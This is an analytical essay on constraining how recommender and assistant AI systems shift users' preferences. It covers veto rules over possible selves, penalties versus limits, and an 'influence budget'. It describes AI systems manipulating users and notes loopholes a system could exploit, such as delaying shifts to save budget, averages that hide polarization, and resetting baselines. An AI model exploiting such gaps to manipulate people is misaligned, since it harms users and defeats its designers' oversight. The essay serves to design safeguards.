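In a 53-day trial described in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), participants changed their settings 248 times and told the system not to recommend something at least 79 times. They could also turn on a more diverse ranking, which had a click-through rate of 62.1 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for the standard one. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option that users control. But clicks measure immediate appeal, so they can't show whether people who chose the more diverse ranking developed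 interests they were glad to have.

Giving people control doesn't necessarily broaden what they see either. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) found signs that readers with more control saw less extreme news, but their news was also less diverse. Readers who were dissatisfied at first became more satisfied, while those who were satisfied at first became less so.

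In the same study, many fewer participants without the extra controls said they had seen a diverse set of articles once they saw the political distribution of what they had read. People who rely on memory may misjudge what a system has been doing, so they should see a record of it when they review a permission.

### What every possible self would accept

Carroll and colleagues' veto rule from 2024 avoids asking for permission by testing a policy against each of the person's possible selves. Let

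$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ when the self $\theta$ rates every step. The policy has *unambiguous desirability* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta .$$

A self is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of coming about. A policy passes the paper's test if it is at least as good as inaction for every reachable self, so inaction always passes. The paper's *ParetoUD* objective adds a second condition to favor improvements. Among the policies that pass, it selects one only if no other is better for some self and worse for none.

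Two of the paper's cases show how this works. In the first, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade them to do either. The numbers for Taylor below are illustrative but follow the paper's ordering. In the second, Diana's AI trainer either nudges her to exercise or does nothing. Her numbers are the paper's rewards for a single step.

| Self that judges | Do nothing | First option | Second option |
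|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, stuck | 0 | Cook: 5 | Teacher: 5 |
| Taylor, as a cook | 0 | Cook: 10 | Teacher: 2 |
| Taylor, as a teacher | 0 | Cook: 2 | Teacher: 10 |
| Diana, tired | 10 | Nudge: −100 | – |
| Diana, energized | −100 | Nudge: 100 | – |

All three of Taylor's selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so ParetoUD allows the AI to persuade Taylor to pursue one. It doesn't determine which one, because the cook and the teacher disagree. Carroll and colleagues suggest that rules for fair collective decisions might help. Diana's tired self objects to the nudge, so the trainer must not nudge her, even though her energized self would gain a great deal. Likewise, the system must not show Bob conspiracy videos, because his original self objects.

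The size of an objection makes no difference. If Taylor as a teacher rated becoming a cook at −0.1 instead of 2, the AI could no longer encourage cooking, even though the other two selves rate it at 5 and 10. An advantage of this strictness is that the rule works without comparing one self's points with another's, since it depends only on how each self rates a policy against inaction.

The rule also doesn't take into account how a policy works. In another of the paper's examples, which it describes as somewhat implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and since he always drinks one less than he aims for, he then drinks two. Every self judges two units better than one, so ParetoUD allows this. But his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing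 his target. An opt-in system could at least ask him before making him anxious.

Requiring agreement from every reachable self can also block help that someone has asked for. Alice may ask for encouragement to eat well, but if the assistant could soothe her into being content and preferring to be left alone, that possible Alice can veto the encouragement. She has this veto even if only manipulation could produce her and the assistant never attempts it.

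Adding ideal selves, such as a fully informed Alice, wouldn't remove this veto. It would make the test harder to pass, because each added self must also prefer the policy to inaction. If inaction is the only policy that passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

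## Limiting how far preferences may drift

A limit on preference change is less strict than giving every possible self a veto. It lets a system change a person's preferences without penalty up to a set amount. A ban, such as the rule against any departure from natural drift, is a limit of zero. Carroll and colleagues came close to the idea of a limit in 2022, when they described safe shifts as a "trust region" within which a system's behavior is safe. But their formula doesn't automatically exempt any change from penalty, because any loss of value under the baseline preferences lowers the system's score.

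Suppose a video app can get more engagement by changing the tastes of three users. A shift of size $d$ gains the app $10d-10d^2$ points from Mia, $20d-10d^2$ from Ravi and $5d-5d^2$ from Tess. The table shows the shift that gives the app its highest score under each rule.

| Rule | Mia | Ravi | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 6 points per unit of shift | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
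| Limit of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The app changes a user's preferences only when the gain exceeds the penalty. It leaves Tess alone because changing her preferences would earn too little, and it changes Ravi's most because that earns the most. The penalty therefore permits the most profitable changes, which the app has the strongest incentive to bring about by manipulation. The limit protects Ravi much better, but it allows a change in Tess that the penalty would have prevented.

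### How a weight and a limit are related

For any one of these users, a designer can choose a penalty that has the same effect as the limit. A penalty of 6 holds Mia at 0.2 because, at that point, further change earns the app 6 points per unit. This rate, at which the score would rise if the designer loosened the limit slightly, is the limit's *Lagrange multiplier*. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that a penalty equal to the multiplier can reproduce the limit's solution in convex problems, which here means that each extra bit of change earns less than the one before. But Ravi's multiplier is 16 and Tess's is 3, so no single penalty reproduces the limit for all three users.

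Sometimes no weight works even for one person. Suppose a habit becomes more profitable as it grows, so that a shift of $d$ earns $10d^2$ points, up to a maximum shift of 1. The app then does best by changing the user completely if the penalty is below 10 points per unit, and by not changing the user at all if it is above 10. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a small problem in which the goal is to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a set level, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. Every weight below 1 breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 pushes $\sin x$ to zero. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warned that lowering a weight slightly could take a system straight from inaction to unsafe behavior, and this is one way that could happen.

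Limits can also be easier to hit. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. A method that raises the weight while the classifier breaks the limit and lowers it when the classifier is within the limit hit the target at 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues add that a company can lower a penalty weight and call it tuning, whereas raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the rule.

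But they recommend limits only for non-negotiable requirements. They think a penalty may be more suitable for something a designer merely wants to discourage, or for a rough proxy with no clear threshold. Preference change arguably fits that description, since nobody has shown that a shift of 0.19 is acceptable and one of 0.21 is not. The better argument for a limit is that it protects people like Ravi, but it does so only if it applies to each person. A limit of 0.3 on the *average* shift of the three users would leave Ravi at 0.7 and Tess at 0, the same result as the penalty of 6.

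### Kanwal and Tran's influence budget

Kanwal and Tran presented the most explicit limit at a workshop in Singapore in January 2026. They want to restrict large or fast preference changes that are mainly due to the system. Their example is a recommender that serves more and more short, stimulating videos because people enjoy them immediately, and so may shorten viewers' attention spans.

The constraint compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, which supplies the baseline. The person's preferences at time $t$ are $\theta_t$, which here excludes beliefs. The divergence between the two policies is

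$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways events could turn out under that policy. A policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t .$$

The *influence budget* $B$ caps the total divergence from the baseline that the system may cause, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the divergence at each step. Among the policies that satisfy these limits and the other conditions, the system chooses the one it expects to be best for the person's well-being.

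The designer also has to choose how to measure distance. In the earlier two-item example, the user's taste moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The straight-line distance between these tastes is 0.89, but the sum of the changes in each coordinate is 1.2, so a cap of 1 would allow the change under the first measure and forbid it under the second. When preferences are hard to observe, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. If 30 percent of users would pick a chess video from a given menu under the reference policy and 50 percent would under the new one, the difference is 0.2.

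Because the budget adds up the divergence over time, how much of it a change uses depends on when the change happens. Over ten steps, a lasting shift of 0.2 that begins at step 1 uses $10\times0.2=2.0$. The same shift uses $2\times0.2=0.4$ if it begins at step 9. A budget of 1 therefore allows only the late shift, although the person ends up with the same preferences either way. This is partly reasonable, since an early change affects more of the person's time. But a system can save most of its budget by waiting until the period is nearly over, and divergence after step 10 isn't counted at all.

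The budget can require a system to undo a change. If a music app with a budget of 1 shifts a listener by 0.2 at step 1 and the shift persists, it uses up the budget by the end of step 5, and the policy is admissible only if the listener is back at the baseline from step 6 onward. The largest shift that can last the whole period is the budget divided by the number of steps, so a budget of 2 allows 0.2 over ten steps but only 0.02 over a hundred. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget nearly bans lasting change. A designer could avoid this by raising the budget in proportion to the length of the period, which would limit the average divergence instead.

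### Changes the formulas miss

Suppose a user would keep a political opinion of 0 under the reference policy, on a scale from −1 to +1. A new policy moves the user to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected opinion is still 0, so the divergence is zero at every step. The policy uses none of its budget, even though it always pushes the user to an extreme.

A designer could catch this by comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the averages. The *Wasserstein distance*, which Kanwal and Tran mention as an option for preferences represented as probabilities, measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, which here would be 1. But across a population it can also miss large changes. If half of all users are at +1 and half at −1, and the two halves swap opinions, everyone has moved by 2 but the distribution is unchanged.

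Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, found a less artificial case. In their model, recommendations pull each user's opinion toward the content. If the recommended opinions have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' own, and users keep almost nothing of their original views, the population looks the same at the end as at the start, but the typical user (by root mean square) has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. They conclude that surveys such as exit polls may show no change even when individuals have changed a great deal.

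Measuring each person's shift before averaging would solve this problem, but it requires knowing what each person would have wanted under the reference policy. Nobody can observe that, because each person experiences only one of the two policies. Group averages are much easier to measure. If about half of users would pick a certain video, a platform needs roughly 1,600 people in each group of an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Individual shifts matter more to users, but a platform has to use a model to estimate them.

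The limit at each step has a different flaw. Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline. With a cap of 0.3, a user can be at the baseline at step 4 and 0.3 away at step 5, and the policy is admissible. Another user who moves by only 0.05 per step reaches 0.35 at step 7, and that policy breaks the rule. The cap allows the sudden change and forbids the gradual one. If preferences are vectors, a designer can limit speed directly by defining the induced shift as

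$$s_t=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]$$

and requiring $\lVert s_t-s_{t-1}\rVert$ to stay below a set value. Comparing only the size of the shift from one step to the next would not be enough. A user who goes from 0.3 on one side of the baseline to 0.3 on the other has moved by 0.6 but is no further from the baseline.

The designer must also decide which baseline to use when the period ends. If the next baseline starts from the person's current preferences, the system gets a fresh budget. With a budget of 2 for every ten steps, it can cause a lasting shift of 0.2 in each period. After five periods in the same direction, the person is 1.0 from where they began, even though the system never exceeded its budget. Five apps, each with its own budget, could have the same combined effect in a single period.

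Keeping the original baseline prevents this accumulation, but then the designer has to predict what the user would want years later without the system. Any lasting interest also keeps counting against the budget. A compromise would be to update the baseline only after the user has seen a record of how their preferences changed and accepted the changes. The user then decides, although the system may have influenced their judgment.

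### Limits that users enforce themselves

People could also set their own limit and use a platform less when they exceed it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person whose next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and whatever they click. Suppose these weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the person starts at −1, and the platform always recommends content at +1. Someone who always clicks ends up at 0. Someone who clicks less whenever their opinion has moved by more than 0.2 ends up no further than −0.8.

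People who click less to limit how far their opinions drift also see less content. A later version of the model, in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), adds social influence and assumes that friends continue to affect people who have stopped clicking. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are both far enough from a person's original opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero. The person can then enforce the limit only by giving up the recommendations, which is worthwhile only if they care enough about keeping their opinion.

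This limit is not paternalistic, since the person chooses it. But the evidence for it comes from theory and simulation, and the model assumes that people know exactly how far their opinions have moved, which is unlikely if the influence is covert. The model also assumes that people return toward their original opinion once they stop clicking. The experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because turning the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes.

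### How well a limit answers the objections

A limit on preference drift leaves some room for discovery. A music app could introduce a listener to something slightly unfamiliar without being penalized. But a listener who would come to love opera changes a great deal, and a low limit would stop her partway. A limit high enough for her would also allow an equally large shift toward betting.

Kanwal and Tran are especially concerned about influence that leaves people worse off, but the formula would give the same divergence if the influence left them better off. They use other conditions to assess whether people end up better or worse off. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer any readily available alternative to what happened. Like the final-reward objective, this condition alone would encourage a system to change people so that they approve of what happened.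 It is more useful combined with a budget, which limits how far the system can shift people's preferences to win their approval.

A single distance also ignores how much a change matters. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. If one number covers all four, a new taste for salty snacks could count as much toward the limit as a loss of religious faith. A designer could set a loose limit for short-term wants and a strict one for values, but many changes don't fit into one layer, such as becoming a vegetarian, which may involve all four.

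The status-quo objection still applies to a limit, which gives present tastes no advantage over nearby ones but rules out distant ones completely. Moving the baseline moves the whole permitted region, so the designer still has to justify the choice of baseline. The paternalism objection also remains, because someone has to choose the baseline, the distance and the budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments. The designer can at least make these judgments easier to dispute by stating the limit in ordinary terms. Users and regulators could check a promise that an app will change how often people pick betting videos from a standard menu by no more than five percentage points, but they could do little with a promise of "0.2" in the coordinates of a neural network.

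Kanwal and Tran propose choosing the baseline to suit the context, such as a human tutor for an educational system. Suppose a student's interest in algebra would be 0.2 without lessons, 0.5 with a human tutor and 0.6 with an AI tutor. A limit of 0.2 would rule out the AI tutor if the baseline were no lessons, a difference of 0.4, but allows it when the baseline is the human tutor, a difference of 0.1. This removes much of the earlier difficulty with teaching and therapy. However, the baseline becomes a target, because an AI tutor that left the student's interest at 0.2 would be 0.3 away from the human tutor and would break the limit by changing the student too little. The choice of human also matters. For a betting app, the obvious comparison might be a casino host whose job is to keep people playing.

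They also propose that requirements should scale with a system's influence. Systems with slight, passing effects may need only a simple model of preferences, while persistent, personalized or highly influential systems need stronger guarantees. It would be wasteful to estimate how a weather app changes its users' values, but much less so for a companion that someone talks to every night. A designer can't know exactly how influential a system is before measuring it, so they would have to decide how carefully to measure based on rough signs, such as how long people use it.

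### Evidence since the proposal

Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch. They report no experiment and leave the distance, the baseline and the size of each limit for later work. As of October 2026, no published test of an influence budget on real users is known. Recent studies have instead measured the kind of influence a budget would restrict.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had initially wanted one. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. A limit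 on the average effect of all conversations could therefore miss a large shift caused by some of them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomized study that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. Designers would need this kind of data to predict how quickly a system would use up its budget. To set the baseline, they would also need to know how much preferences change without the system. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep up with changing preferences, reports surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences and life events. But people already use recommenders in daily life, so such surveys can't show what preferences would be like without them.

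A limit also needs more accurate estimates than a penalty does. A penalty can improve a system if the user model only ranks policies correctly, as the learned model did in the 2022 simulation, but enforcing a limit requires the model to estimate the size of the shift accurately. Carroll and colleagues' figures imply a distance from initial preferences of about 7.6 for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender trained on the true simulated users, but the learned model estimated 4.3. A designer who set a limit of 5 and relied on that model would have approved the system.
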